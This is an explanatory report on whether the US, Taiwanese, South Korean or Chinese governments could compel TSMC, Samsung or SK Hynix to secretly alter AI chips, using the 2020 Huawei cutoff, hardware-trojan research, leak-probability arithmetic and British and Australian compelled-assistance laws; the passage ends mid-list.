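# Could a government force TSMC, Samsung or SK Hynix to tamper with chips?

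## The chipmakers, the chips they make and what tampering means

Three East Asian companies make most of the chips that run advanced artificial intelligence (AI). Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes most of the processors. SK Hynix and Samsung Electronics, both South Korean, make most of the fast memory that sits beside those processors, and Samsung also has a smaller business making processors for other firms. The governments of the United States, Taiwan, South Korea and China each have some power over these companies. The United States used its power openly in 2020, when its rules ended TSMC's production for the Chinese company Huawei.

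A government might also want a chipmaker to alter its chips without telling the buyer. There is no public case of a state forcing TSMC, Samsung or SK Hynix to do this. Whether a state could depends partly on the law and partly on who handles the chip at each stage of production, and in which country.

### What the three companies make

TSMC is a foundry, a company that manufactures chips to other companies' designs. It opened in 1987 with a commitment never to compete with its customers, and it has never sold a chip under its own name. According to its annual report for 2025, TSMC made 12,682 different products for 534 customers. Customers headquartered in North America brought in 75% of its revenue, and Chinese customers 9%. The AI chips it makes include the graphics processing units (GPUs) that Nvidia and AMD sell for training and running AI models, and custom chips that a single customer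 orders for its own use.

TSMC took 75% of the world's foundry revenue in the third quarter of 2026, according to Counterpoint Research's *Q3 2026 Highlights*. Samsung came second with 6%, and SMIC, China's largest foundry, third with 5%. TrendForce's *Global Foundry Revenue Approaches US$53.49 Billion in 2Q26* (2026) gives similar shares for the previous quarter, 72.5% for TSMC and 5.9% for Samsung. TSMC's own figure for 2025 is lower, at 40%, only because the company measures itself against a wider market that includes packaging, testing and the chips that firms like Intel make for themselves.

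All of these figures cover every sort of foundry work, down to cheap chips for cars and televisions. At the advanced end, where AI processors belong, TSMC's lead is probably larger. In January 2025 China Brief's *Star Hostage* put its share of 5-nanometre production at 70–80% and expected more than 90% at 3 nanometres. (The nanometre figure is a label for a generation of manufacturing technology; smaller is newer.)

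Memory is a separate business from processors. An AI processor needs data faster than ordinary memory can supply it, so manufacturers stack memory chips and place the stacks next to the processor. The result is called high-bandwidth memory (HBM). According to Counterpoint Research's *Global DRAM and HBM Market Share*, SK Hynix had 50% of HBM revenue in the second quarter of 2026, Samsung had 33% and the American company Micron had 18%. A year earlier, SK Hynix had 64% and Samsung had 15%.

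Samsung may already have overtaken SK Hynix in HBM sales. 권 (2026), in *삼성전자, 3분기 HBM 매출서 SK하이닉스 추월 전망…번스타인 분석*, reported an estimate by the investment firm Bernstein that Samsung sold $8.7 billion of HBM in the third quarter and SK Hynix $7.6 billion. Bernstein based the estimate on Korean export statistics, so it is less precise than a company's accounts. Whichever leads, the two Korean firms together hold most of the market, and Micron is the only other supplier in Counterpoint's count.

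Samsung is the only one of the three in both the foundry and memory businesses. Its foundry also makes some of the base dies for HBM stacks. A base die is the logic chip at the bottom of a stack, and all data entering or leaving the memory passes through it.

### Where the fabs stand

A fab is a factory that makes circuits on silicon wafers. The table groups the main fabs by the government that controls the territory they are in.

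| Government with jurisdiction | TSMC | Samsung | SK Hynix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Taiwan | Hsinchu, Taichung, Tainan, Kaohsiung | – | – |
| South Korea | – | Giheung, Hwaseong, Pyeongtaek | Icheon, Cheongju |
| United States | Phoenix (Arizona), Camas (Washington) | Austin and Taylor (Texas) | – |
| Japan | Kumamoto | – | – |
| China | Nanjing, Shanghai | Xi'an | Wuxi, Dalian |

TSMC's manufacturing is concentrated in Taiwan. The company lists eleven fabs there, six of them very large plants for 12-inch wafers, compared with two in the United States, two in China and one in Japan, which it runs through a majority-owned subsidiary. Its Nanjing fab, in China, accounts for roughly 3% of its capacity, according to TrendForce.

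The newest technology is also in Taiwan. Tom's Hardware's *Analyzing TSMC's fab expansion roadmap* lists 2-nanometre production as ramping up in Hsinchu and Kaohsiung, while the Arizona buildings for the same process are still under construction. Arizona has one working 4-nanometre fab, according to *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). A second fab there is due to receive its equipment in the last quarter of 2026 and a third in September 2027.

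A government can send inspectors, police or court orders to a plant on territory it controls. (Beijing claims Taiwan, but Taiwan's own government runs the island.) Governments can also exert power through a company's headquarters, export rules and funding. TSMC's managers in Phoenix work for a company based in Hsinchu, so Taiwan's government can put pressure on their superiors. US export rules cover many chips that foreign fabs make with American tools. The US Commerce Department awarded Samsung up to $4.745 billion for its Texas project, according to NIST's *Samsung Electronics (Texas)*. More than one government may therefore have power over the same plant, and they may want different things from it.

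### One processor from design file to shipment

Nvidia's GB300, an AI processor of its Blackwell generation, shows how this works for a single product.

The GB300 starts as a design file that specifies the shape of every layer of the chip. Nvidia's engineers create the file by laying out the circuits in design software, usually with some ready-made circuit blocks from other firms. Nvidia holds the design at this stage, but it has no fab, so it sends the file to TSMC.

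The next step is to turn the file into masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer. Machines in the fab use light to print a mask's pattern onto a silicon wafer, then add, remove or treat material before printing the next layer on top. Workers cut the finished wafer into dies, each a copy of the chip. TSMC has custody of the wafers from the first layer to the last. In July, Saleem (2026) reported in *NVIDIA's First Made-In-America GB300 GPUs Roll Off TSMC's Arizona-Based Fab 21* that the Phoenix plant had produced some of the first American-made GB300s.

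A bare die can't be used until packaging connects it to memory and the rest of the system. The Arizona dies are flown to Taiwan for this step. *Nvidia and Intel tout homegrown American chip supply chain prowess* (James, 2026) found the same month that every Blackwell die from Arizona, including those for the GB300, was still sent there for packaging. TSMC's packaging process, CoWoS, places the processor and its HBM stacks side by side on a base with very fine wiring.

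SK Hynix, Samsung or Micron designs the HBM, makes the dies and stacks them, so the memory reaches the packaging plant as a finished part. Samsung packages its HBM in South Chungcheong province, 권 notes, and SK Hynix's production bases are in North Chungcheong and Gyeonggi. In September 2026, 22% of Korea's HBM exports went to Malaysia.

Testing and shipment come next. TSMC and specialist contractors both sell testing as a service. The tests show whether a chip does what its design specifies. Chips that pass go to the firms that build them into boards and servers, and from there to data centres.

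Nvidia relies on other companies to look after the chip from the time it sends off the design file until it gets back a finished processor. A GB300 made in Arizona is under American jurisdiction as a wafer and Taiwanese jurisdiction during packaging, and its memory most likely comes from a plant under South Korean jurisdiction. TSMC's plants in China play no part in making it, because they use much older processes.

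This route will probably get shorter. Focus Taiwan's *TSMC, Amkor sign 10-year deal to boost advanced chip packaging in U.S* (2026) reported a June agreement between TSMC and Amkor, an American packaging and testing company, to expand that work in the United States. TSMC also plans two advanced packaging plants there. Once enough of this capacity is running, a processor could go from wafer to finished package in the United States without passing through Taiwan, although its memory would often still come from Korea. TSMC would still handle the processor, and Amkor would be one more company that does.

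### Hardware trojans

A hardware trojan is a hidden, deliberate change to a chip that leaks data, weakens security or makes the chip fail when triggered. *A Survey of Chip-Based Hardware Backdoors* (Sahu, 2024) uses "trojan" and "backdoor" interchangeably.

"Deliberate" rules out honest mistakes such as Spectre and Meltdown, two flaws that let programs read memory they had no right to read. Those flaws were unintended results of designers' efforts to make processors faster. "Hidden" rules out features that the buyer knows about, though this boundary is less firm. Sahu, for instance, counts Intel's Management Engine as a backdoor, although Intel sells it as a tool for remote administration and denies the charge. The narrower definition is more useful here because tampering, unlike an unpopular product feature, is kept secret from the customer.

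The harm can take three forms:

- **Leak.** The chip passes out information that should stay inside it. In an AI processor this might be an encryption key, or part of a model's weights, the numbers that the model acquired in training and that make up most of its commercial value.
- **Weakened security.** The chip works normally, but one of its protections has a hole in it. A check on who may run software, say, lets through anyone who knows the trick.
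- **Failure on command.** The chip stops, slows down or gives wrong results when some condition occurs, such as a date or a particular input.

These condense a longer scheme by Tehranipoor and colleagues, which Sahu reports. The scheme sorts trojans by their physical form, by what activates them and by what they do, which may be to deny service, change functions, leak information or degrade performance. Ordinary testing offers limited protection because a trojan can wait for a rare combination of events and have no visible effect until it occurs. A chip with billions of transistors has far too many possible combinations to test them all.

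Sahu identifies three stages at which someone could feasibly insert a trojan: design, fabrication, and the final stage of assembly, testing and packaging. The foundry controls fabrication, and TSMC also packages the GB300. SK Hynix and Samsung design their own memory products as well as making them, so they control all three stages. But Sahu groups memory and processors together for simplicity, so the survey provides little information about whether a trojan in an HBM stack would be easier or harder to make than one in a processor, or how much damage it could do.

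The US military has worried about tampering for years. *Supply Chain Risk in Leading-Edge Integrated Circuits* (Odell, DiLorenzo and colleagues, 2021), a study for the US Army, explains that the Defense Department sorts the risks to its chips into counterfeits, supply disruption and "malicious insertion". The department had set up a Trusted Foundry programme to get custom chips from a secure American source, at first IBM. When IBM gave up manufacturing, the programme lost its only foundry capable of the most advanced work. The study cites an estimate that the department bought less than 1% of the world's chips, which gave it little influence over manufacturers. The department's concern is good evidence that informed customers take insertion seriously, but it isn't evidence that anyone has done it at TSMC or Samsung.

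There is very little evidence of that second kind of tampering. Researchers have demonstrated trojans as proofs of concept, but Sahu found a "striking lack" of publicly confirmed real-world cases. The best-known allegation is a 2018 Bloomberg report that Chinese spies had planted tiny chips on server motherboards from the American company Super Micro. The companies involved strongly denied it, and no conclusive proof has appeared. Even if the report is true, it describes adding a part to a circuit board, which is much cruder than changing a processor inside a fab.

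Sahu offers several explanations for the scarcity. Cases may exist without the public hearing of them, because good trojans are extremely hard to find, some may pass for accidental flaws, and companies that find one have reasons to keep quiet. Sahu also suggests that the risk is too high for what an attacker stands to gain, in which case there may be few cases. No one can tell from the public record which explanation carries more weight. Inserting a trojan during fabrication is technically possible, but nobody has shown publicly that it is common.

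### Cutoff orders and tampering orders

Sahu mentions in passing that the company that designs a chip may build in a backdoor "voluntarily or upon compulsion by the government". For an Nvidia processor, that company is Nvidia. An order to TSMC would be stranger, because the government would be telling a manufacturer to alter another company's design and deliver the altered chips as genuine.

A cutoff order is a government order not to make or ship chips for a named customer or use, and the Huawei case is the leading example. A tampering order is a government order to alter a chip without telling the customer. A public rule that all AI processors must include some security feature would be neither, since buyers would know about the feature and could decide whether to keep buying.

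Both kinds of order would go to the same companies, but a government that can enforce one can't necessarily enforce the other. Even if Washington could make TSMC drop a customer as large as Huawei, that wouldn't show it could make TSMC do other things. A government may have power over a chipmaker only because it controls something the company needs, such as tools, licences or permission to ship. That control may be enough to stop a sale without giving any official a say in what happens on the production line. Conversely, a government with a fab on its soil might be able to get access to the wafers but have no influence over the company's choice of customers. With the GB300, the United States, Taiwan and South Korea each have power over a different part of the sequence, and power over one part may be of little use for directing another.

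## How the United States cut Huawei off from TSMC in 2020

Huawei, the Chinese maker of phones and telecoms equipment, designs many of its own chips through its subsidiary HiSilicon. Until 2020, TSMC manufactured the most advanced of them. TSMC doesn't name its large customers in its accounts, but it reported that its second-largest accounted for 14% of revenue in 2019, up from less than 10% in 2018. Gizchina's *Huawei Contributed $5.1 Billion In Revenue To TSMC In 2019* (2020) identifies that customer as Huawei. Apple, the largest customer, accounted for 23%.

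For a year, TSMC lawfully ignored a US attempt to isolate Huawei. The US then changed its rules, and within four months TSMC had given up all of its business with Huawei.

### Why TSMC could keep supplying Huawei in 2019

On 16 May 2019 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export controls, put Huawei and 68 of its foreign affiliates on the Entity List. Companies on this list may not receive goods covered by US export controls without a licence, and BIS said it would normally refuse one for Huawei. According to Fortune (2024), the United States was concerned that Beijing could use Huawei's technology for espionage, which Huawei denies.

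Google and other firms cut ties with Huawei within days. But TSMC announced on 23 May that it would keep supplying Huawei because its own checks had found that the shipments complied with trade rules (Taipei Times, 2019).

TSMC could do this because a listing restricts only goods "subject to" the US export regulations, and chips made in Taiwan often weren't. One way for a foreign-made product to come under the regulations was to contain controlled American content worth more than 25% of its value (Leiter, 2020, *Commerce Department's New Export-Related Restrictions Inhibit Semiconductor Design*). American machines in the fab don't count towards this figure because they don't become part of the chip.

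The other way was the foreign direct product rule, which applies US export controls to goods made abroad with US technology or equipment. The rule already existed in 2019 but was narrow. It mainly covered products sensitive enough for national security controls, and only when they were going to certain countries. An ordinary phone processor could be made entirely on American machines and still not be covered.

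Some people in Washington called this a loophole. Leiter, a lawyer at Skadden, objected to the word because companies that kept supplying Huawei were applying the rules correctly. TSMC's conduct in 2019 is therefore useful evidence too. It kept supplying Huawei despite the US government's disapproval, and stopped only when the law required it to.

### The rule of 15 May 2020

In 2020, BIS changed the foreign direct product rule only for Huawei and its listed affiliates. The Commerce Department accused them of "stepped-up efforts to undermine" the 2019 listing, according to the American law firm WilmerHale (2020). Huawei accused the US government of bad faith.

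The rule that BIS published in the Federal Register (2020) took effect on 15 May, four days before publication. The export-control statute exempts BIS from the usual duty to give notice and hear comments before a rule takes effect, so BIS invited comments when the rule was already in force.

When TSMC made a processor in Taiwan that HiSilicon had designed for a Huawei phone, TSMC had to answer four questions to find out whether it could ship the chip.

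1. Who designed it? HiSilicon did, and BIS had marked its entry on the Entity List with a footnote that triggers the new rule. If another firm had designed the chip without Huawei's involvement, the May rule would not have applied.
2. Did anyone use American software or tools to make it? A chip meets this condition if one "major component" of the fab is the product of specified US technology or software. BIS defined a major component as any equipment essential to production, including testing equipment. One such machine is enough, and the machine need not have been built in the United States. HiSilicon's design software matters separately: if Huawei creates a design with specified software of this kind, the design file itself comes under US controls.
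3. Who will receive it? The rule applies if TSMC knows that the chip is going to Huawei. "Knowledge" includes awareness of a high probability, and a company that deliberately avoids finding out can still count as knowing. With HiSilicon as the customer, there was no doubt.
4. Does the shipment need a licence? Yes, and BIS would presumably refuse it. There was one temporary exception, for chips that had entered production before 15 May and left Taiwan before 14 September.

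BIS claimed authority over the chip because of the equipment used to make it, regardless of where the foundry had its headquarters. This allowed it to regulate a Taiwanese company's sale to a Chinese one. Leiter described this part of the rule as aimed squarely at foreign foundries such as TSMC. American chip designers could keep using the same foundries.

### From the last order to the last shipment

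On 18 May, the first working day after the announcement, the Japanese newspaper Nikkei reported that TSMC had stopped taking new orders from Huawei. TSMC replied that it didn't disclose order details and that the report was "purely market rumour", according to the South China Morning Post's *Taiwan chip maker TSMC stops new Huawei orders after US restrictions*.

Two months later, TSMC confirmed the substance of the report. On its *Q2 2020 Earnings Call* (2020), the chairman, Mark Liu, told investors that TSMC had accepted no new orders from Huawei and started no new production for it since 15 May. Liu also said that TSMC did not plan to ship to Huawei after the September deadline, Caixin Global (2020) reported. BIS had not yet issued a final version of the rule, so its terms could still change when TSMC gave up these orders.

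The four-month grace period also made it easier to comply. Advanced chips take months to produce, and without the grace period TSMC would have had to abandon unfinished wafers. BIS later said it had worked with many producers to choose the length. When one commenter asked for an extension to November, BIS refused, noting that no other producer had requested one.

Huawei appears to have used the time to build up stock. According to TSMC, "Customer B" fell from 14% of revenue in 2019 to 12% in 2020. But TSMC's total revenue grew so much that Customer B's purchases rose from about NT$153 billion to NT$167 billion. If Customer B is Huawei, as the 14% figure suggests, Huawei bought more in the first eight and a half months of 2020 than in all of 2019.

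The May rule restricted only chips that Huawei had designed, so Huawei could still buy a standard phone chip that another company had designed and TSMC had made. Commenters pointed out this gap, and the Bureau of Industry and Security closed it on 17 August with its *Addition of Huawei Non-U.S. Affiliates to the Entity List* (2020).

The August version widened the rule to cover products of a fab with the relevant American equipment "no matter from whose design", if Huawei was the buyer, an intermediary, the recipient or the end user. It also covered chips that other firms would build into parts or equipment for Huawei. BIS added 38 more Huawei affiliates to the Entity List, many of them cloud-computing units, and rejected a request to exempt older kinds of chip. But it would consider licences case by case for products that could support only 4G or earlier networks.

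The table shows how the rules treated two chips that were made in Taiwan with American tools but had too little American content to reach the 25% threshold.

| Chip going to Huawei | From 16 May 2019 | From 15 May 2020 | From 17 August 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone processor designed by HiSilicon | No licence needed | Licence needed | Licence needed |
| Standard phone chip designed by another firm | No licence needed | No licence needed | Licence needed |

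TSMC reported in its next annual report that it had shipped nothing to Huawei since 15 September 2020.

The August change mattered more to Samsung and SK Hynix, because they sold memory chips of their own design to Huawei, and the May rule mostly did not cover those. Press reports in September 2020 said that both companies would stop selling chips to Huawei in the middle of that month. In 2023, after a teardown of a new Huawei phone revealed SK Hynix memory, SK Hynix said that it had done no business with Huawei since the restrictions began and that it was investigating. Both companies therefore seem to have complied, but the evidence is weaker than it is for TSMC, which gave its investors dates and later published revenue figures.

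### Why a Taiwanese company obeyed

TSMC couldn't make advanced chips without American suppliers. Counterpoint Research estimated that three US companies, Applied Materials, Lam Research and KLA, together had more than 40% of the market for chipmaking equipment in 2019. The three largest vendors of chip-design software were also American.

On the July 2020 call, an analyst asked whether TSMC might build an advanced production line with no American content in the next five or ten years. Management answered that progress without it would be "extremely difficult" and that the company wasn't trying to build such a line. Leiter thought the rule might eventually push foundries towards non-American tools, but that shift could not help TSMC before September.

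Disobeying could also have been very expensive. TechSpot notes that fines for breaking US export controls can reach twice the value of the transactions. If TSMC had kept selling Huawei $5.1 billion of chips a year, the maximum fine for one year's sales would have been about $10 billion, close to TSMC's 2019 net income of $11.2 billion.

BIS usually settles for much less. The German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over $72 million in illicit sales to Huawei (Morales 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty*). Seagate, an American maker of disk drives, paid $300 million in 2023 over more than $1.1 billion of sales to Huawei.

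TSMC would probably have feared a ban on receiving American goods more than a fine. BIS can deny a company its export privileges, and Mondaq describes how the agency used this threat against the toolmaker Applied Materials in February 2026. Applied Materials paid a fine and accepted a three-year denial order, which BIS suspended for as long as the company kept to the settlement. A similar order against TSMC could have interrupted the supply of new machines, spare parts and software to all its advanced fabs.

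TSMC had less to lose by obeying because demand for advanced chips was rising and other customers wanted the capacity Huawei would give up. In July 2020, TSMC forecast that its revenue for the year would grow by more than 20% in US dollars, after accounting for the new rule. It later reported growth of 31.4%.

TSMC gave up a buyer worth a seventh of its revenue, but it did so during a boom, when other buyers were waiting. The case is therefore weaker evidence of American power than the size of the lost customer suggests. If complying had left its fabs empty for a year, TSMC might have pushed harder for licences, lobbied for a longer grace period or looked for ways round the rule. I would still expect it to have complied, because the threat to its tools is so serious, but the events of 2020 did not test that.

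China had less immediate leverage. In January 2021, after TSMC had already stopped shipping to Huawei, China adopted a blocking statute, which lets Chinese companies seek damages from firms that harm them by complying with foreign rules. TSMC warned investors that the statute could expose it to significant legal liability.

### Arizona and Taipei

TSMC says it announced its first advanced American fab on 15 May, the day the rule took effect. Reuters reported the announcement on 14 May, probably because of the time difference. TSMC planned a $12 billion plant in Arizona that would make 20,000 wafers a month on a 5-nanometre process from 2024.

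There is no public evidence that TSMC offered to build the American plant in return for gentler treatment, and it lost its Huawei business anyway. The timing still invites suspicion, though Leiter called the plant and the Huawei restrictions unrelated. Liu told investors on the July call that high costs had previously ruled out an American plant, and that the US administration had begun to encourage the company on this point in about December 2019. Rumours that BIS would tighten the Huawei rules had circulated for months, so the two sets of discussions probably overlapped.

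In 2020 the United States could influence TSMC mainly through the company's suppliers and the threat of penalties. The Arizona plant mattered more later, because by promising public money for it, the United States also began to gain influence over a factory on its own territory.

Taiwan's government had no formal part in the cutoff. BIS required an American licence for shipments from Taiwan to China and didn't need Taipei's consent. TSMC cited the US regulations, not an instruction from Taipei, as the reason for its decision. Taipei did not stop the company from complying, but that alone doesn't show whether it supported the rule or saw no good way to resist it.

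### TSMC dies in a Huawei AI processor

In 2024, four years after TSMC stopped shipping to Huawei, the Canadian research firm TechInsights took apart a Huawei Ascend 910B AI processor and found a die made by TSMC.

The die had apparently come through Sophgo, a Chinese chip designer that was a TSMC customer. TechSpot, citing Reuters, reported that Huawei gave its design to Sophgo, which passed it to TSMC as if it were an ordinary order. The South China Morning Post carried a Reuters report that Sophgo's TSMC-made chip matched the one in the Ascend 910B.

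TSMC suspended shipments to Sophgo in October 2024. According to Taiwan News, it also told American and Taiwanese authorities that a customer's chip might have reached a restricted company. The US government blacklisted Sophgo in January 2025.

A chip for Huawei needed a licence no matter who designed it, so changing the name on the design did not make the sale lawful. But the requirement applied only if TSMC knew, or had good reason to know, that Huawei was behind the order, and on paper Sophgo was both the designer and the buyer.

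Companies had foreseen the difficulty in 2020. One commenter asked BIS how companies could "possibly delve that deeply into the supply chains" of their customers and suppliers. BIS referred firms to its definition of knowledge and its guidance on checking customers. The Edge Singapore reported in 2025 that TSMC had warned that its ability to keep chips from restricted users was limited.

In April 2025 Reuters, citing two unnamed sources, reported that TSMC might have to pay $1 billion or more to settle a US investigation. Since the maximum fine is twice the value of the transactions, a penalty of that size would imply at least $500 million of sales. That would be far more than a few stray chips, but small compared with the $5.1 billion Huawei spent openly in 2019.

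BIS had not fined TSMC $1 billion by February 2026. Fenwick's *Applied Materials Pays $252 Million Penalty for Export Violations Involving SMIC* (2026) described that month's fine of just over $252 million as the second-highest in BIS history, which rules out an earlier $1 billion fine against TSMC. No settlement with TSMC appears to have been made public since. The two may still be negotiating, or BIS may have decided that TSMC was deceived and not at fault.

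The United States has since made foundries check more carefully whose chips they are making. In November 2026, TSMC reportedly paused shipments to Chinese designers within days of a new rule (Morales, 2026, *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers*).

### What BIS did not ask TSMC to do

Sophgo's orders got through because TSMC hadn't found out who was behind them. No public evidence shows that TSMC knowingly defied the order. TSMC stopped taking orders that were plainly from Huawei on the day the rule took effect, and stopped shipping them when the grace period ended. This is strong evidence that the United States can use a public order to make TSMC drop a major customer quickly, at least while other customers are ready to take its place.

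The 2020 rule gave BIS no authority to change a chip's design or direct work inside a fab, so the Huawei cutoff is not evidence that the United States could make TSMC alter a chip. TSMC could also explain the cutoff openly to its investors, its customers and Huawei, which a tampering order would not allow. Business from customers like Apple and Nvidia made it easy for TSMC to give up Huawei, and TSMC would risk that business if it secretly altered their chips.

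## What an order to tamper needs that an order to stop selling does not

TSMC obeyed the Huawei rule mostly by not doing things. To tamper with a chip, people have to do skilled work on it and then keep quiet. A government that wanted a chipmaker to do this would need five things:

1. Authority or a credible threat. Managers must believe that they have to obey, either because of a law or because the government can do the company serious harm.
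2. Access to someone able to make the change. This has to be a person who handles the design data, the wafers or the package, and whom the government can reach directly or through the company.
3. Technical help. The change has to do what the government wants inside another company's design, while the rest of the chip keeps working and passing its tests.
4. Secrecy. The customer must not find out, and neither must most of the chipmaker's staff or any other government with power over the company.
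5. A means of checking. Officials have to be able to tell whether the company made the change and whether it works.

A cutoff order needs only authority or a threat, and a way to check that sales have stopped. BIS didn't have to send anyone into a fab or give TSMC technical instructions. Checking was fairly easy because shipments leave customs and accounting records, and anyone can buy the customer's products and open them up. TechInsights found a TSMC die in Huawei's Ascend processor by doing the latter.

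A government would find it much harder to check that a company had tampered with its chips than that it had stopped selling them. A reluctant company could ship normal chips and claim to have complied. It could also say the change was impossible, and few officials would know enough to argue. If the government's own specialists had designed the change, they could buy a chip and test whether it responded as planned, but if they had left the method to the company, they would largely have to take its word.

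The need for technical help is a bigger obstacle at TSMC than at the memory makers. TSMC receives the pattern for every layer of an Nvidia processor, but its engineers don't necessarily know what each circuit is for. Nvidia's designers know best, and they are the people the government wants to deceive. SK Hynix and Samsung design their own memory, so they already have most of the knowledge they would need to alter it.

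Secrecy also makes the threat of punishment less convincing. BIS could openly fine TSMC for breaking a public rule, but a government that wants to punish a company for refusing a secret order has to reveal the order or find another excuse. A regulator with wide discretion over licences may not need much of an excuse, but the company could still threaten to reveal the order.

### Who inside a foundry would have to know

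An order to the company would probably go first to a senior executive, who would want a lawyer's opinion. A manager would then have to choose people to do the work, including someone who prepares customers' design data for production and engineers who understand the manufacturing process well enough to judge whether the altered chip would still work.

Employees who aren't part of the plan might notice the tampering. Inspectors compare wafers with what the design should produce. Test engineers investigate odd results, and security staff keep records of who opened a customer's files. The engineers who deal with the customer have to explain any unexpected change in performance. Managers could tell some of these people about the tampering and give others a cover story, such as that the change is a routine correction. Cover stories limit how many people know, but anyone who is given one might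 realize it is false.

There is no public count of how many people it would take to tamper with chips at TSMC, Samsung or SK Hynix. The number would depend on the change and the stage of production. It would also include the officials who wrote the order and any outside specialists who helped.

### Three ways for a state to get a chip altered

A government could order the company to tamper with its chips. Management could then assign staff, provide equipment and explain away oddities, but executives and lawyers would know about the order and might resist it.

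Alternatively, officials could pressure a few employees without the company's knowledge, for example by threatening to prosecute them or harm their relatives. This would keep the number of people involved small, but the employees would have to get past their colleagues' checks without help from management, and the company would have strong reason to investigate if it discovered them.

A state could also tamper with chips without the company's knowledge, by breaking into its computer network or having an intelligence officer take a job there under false pretences. This isn't coercion, because nobody at the company has given in to pressure. A capable intelligence service may well prefer this approach, but its success wouldn't show whether the state could force TSMC to help. If a trojan is found in future, investigators might not be able to tell from the altered chip alone whether the company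 obeyed an order or was infiltrated.

### How long the secret might last

Suppose each person who knows about the alteration has a 1% chance of disclosing it in any one year, independently of the others. Twenty people over three years make 60 person-years, so the chance that nobody talks is 0.99^60, or about 55%. With 200 people it is 0.99^600, or about 0.2%.

| People who know | Secret survives 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
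|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 95% | 86% | 61% |
| 20 | 82% | 55% | 13% |
| 200 | 13% | 0.2% | Effectively zero |

AI processors may stay in data centres for several years, and people who worked on the alteration will still know about it after they change jobs. The three-year column is therefore more relevant than the time it takes to make the chips.

The 1% is an illustration, not a measurement, and the answer depends heavily on it. If each person's yearly chance were 0.1%, 200 people would have the same 55% chance of lasting three years as 20 people have at 1%.

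It is also doubtful that each person's chance of talking is independent of the others'. The people involved would work under the same threats and in the same culture, so they might all be discreet or all be unreliable. Suppose there is a 50% chance that none of them would ever talk and a 50% chance that each has a 2% yearly chance of talking. The average is still 1% a year, but 200 people would now keep the secret for three years about half the time. However, one disclosure or investigation could also prompt others to come forward.

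The calculation also leaves out the chance that a customer finds the tampering by examining the chip, which could happen even if everyone involved stays silent. But a government may not need to keep the secret forever. If it wants a rival's chips to fail once during a war, the secret only has to last until then.

The best-known published model is in the physicist David Robert Grimes's 2016 paper *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*. He estimated how readily insiders talk using data from three exposed scandals: a US surveillance programme, the Tuskegee syphilis study and misconduct in the FBI's forensic laboratory. He concluded that conspiracies of 1,000 people or more "quickly become untenable".

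The later paper *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* repeats the formula, which differs slightly from the calculation above. If *N* people each have a yearly chance *p* of talking, the yearly rate of exposure is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*, and the secret lasts *t* years with probability e^(−rate × *t*). At 1% a year, a secret known to 20 people has a 58% chance of lasting three years, and one known to 200 has a 7% chance. The figure for 200 people is higher than in the table because the formula caps the rate at one exposure a year, however many people know.

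Grimes's estimate of *p* is far below 1%. According to The Correspondent, Grimes calculated that 411,000 NASA employees could have hidden a faked Moon landing for 3.68 years. If exposure becomes 95% likely at that point, each employee's yearly chance of talking is roughly four in a million. At that rate, 200 people would have a more than 99% chance of keeping a secret for three years.

That figure is almost certainly too optimistic for a chipmaker. Hagen (2022) points out in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that Grimes's model counts everyone at the institutions involved as an insider, although most of them probably had no idea what was going on. Spreading one leak over thousands of people who knew nothing understates the chance that a person who does know will leak, but the three cases don't show by how much.

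Hagen's other objections suggest that secrets may last longer than Grimes believed. Grimes could only study secrets that came out, and nobody knows how many never did. Grimes also assumed that one leak is enough, but people often don't believe a leaker who has no proof. In 2006 Mark Klein, a technician at the American telephone company AT&T, alleged that the company was giving the National Security Agency access to huge amounts of data. Newspapers reported it and Congress took an interest, but little changed. People might also doubt a TSMC engineer who claimed that a customer's chips contained a trojan, though the customer could test the claim by examining its own chips.

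*The Declining Half-Life of Secrets*, a 2015 Just Security essay, argues that intelligence secrets that might once have lasted 25 years now come out much sooner. Leakers can publish online without persuading a newspaper, contractors have replaced many lifelong employees, and agencies depend on companies with no tradition of keeping government secrets. The essay argues from examples and doesn't measure a half-life. It also applies only partly to foundries, because their employees are used to guarding secrets. But those secrets belong to the foundries' customers, and employees would have to betray those customers to carry out a tampering order.

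This work doesn't give a reliable estimate of the risk of a leak at a chipmaker. The comparison between group sizes holds up best. A secret shared by 200 people is far more likely to leak than one shared by 20, unless the larger group is much more discreet. A government would therefore want as few people as possible to know, even though a small group would find the technical work and the concealment harder.

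### Laws that let a government order secret changes

Some democracies, including Britain and Australia, have passed laws that come close to a power to order tampering. These laws provide for compelled assistance, which is help that a company must legally give the state, often under a duty of secrecy. Britain and Australia don't control the three chipmakers' main fabs, but their laws show what such a power looks like in statute.

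Under section 253 of Britain's *Investigatory Powers Act 2016*, the Home Secretary can give a company a technical capability notice, which requires it to be able to help when the authorities have a warrant or similar authorisation. The notice may cover the company's equipment, the security of its services or the removal of encryption it has applied. The Home Secretary must consider the notice necessary and proportionate, and a Judicial Commissioner, a judge who reviews surveillance powers, must approve it. The notice can go to a company outside Britain and require action abroad.

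Section 255 of the *Investigatory Powers Act 2016* bars the company and its employees from disclosing "the existence or contents of the notice" without the Home Secretary's permission. The Home Secretary must consult the company beforehand, and the notice lapses after two years unless it is renewed or its requirements are extended. If the company refuses to comply, the government can ask a court for an injunction, in some cases against a company abroad.

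The act also allows national security notices, and under Part 9 any conduct they require is "lawful for all purposes". That would reassure a company worried about lawsuits from its customers, though a British statute can't stop them from suing in Taiwan or California. A technical capability notice can only go to postal and telecommunications operators, or to firms planning to become operators. A foundry that makes processors for other companies doesn't obviously qualify.

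Australia's law reaches further into manufacturing. Part 15 of the *Telecommunications Act 1997*, which parliament added in 2018, covers companies that make components for customers' telecoms equipment likely to end up in Australia, and companies that make data-processing devices for use there. Its plain wording could include a chipmaker.

Australian agencies can ask such a company for voluntary help or issue a compulsory notice. The Attorney-General can also order a company to build a new capability if another minister approves. The help can include installing equipment, modifying a technology and concealing the authorities' covert actions. A person who reveals a notice without authorisation can go to prison for five years, although companies may publish the total number they receive. A company that complies is immune from civil liability under Australian law.

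The same law has several limits that would get in the way of chip tampering:

- A notice can't require a "systemic weakness" in encryption or authentication, meaning one that affects a whole class of technology. An agency may target technology connected with a particular person, but not if this puts other people's information at risk. A change to a chip's manufacturing pattern goes into every chip made from that pattern, so it would be hard to confine to one person.
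- The power to order concealment doesn't extend to false statements or dishonest conduct. Delivering altered chips as genuine would come very close to both.
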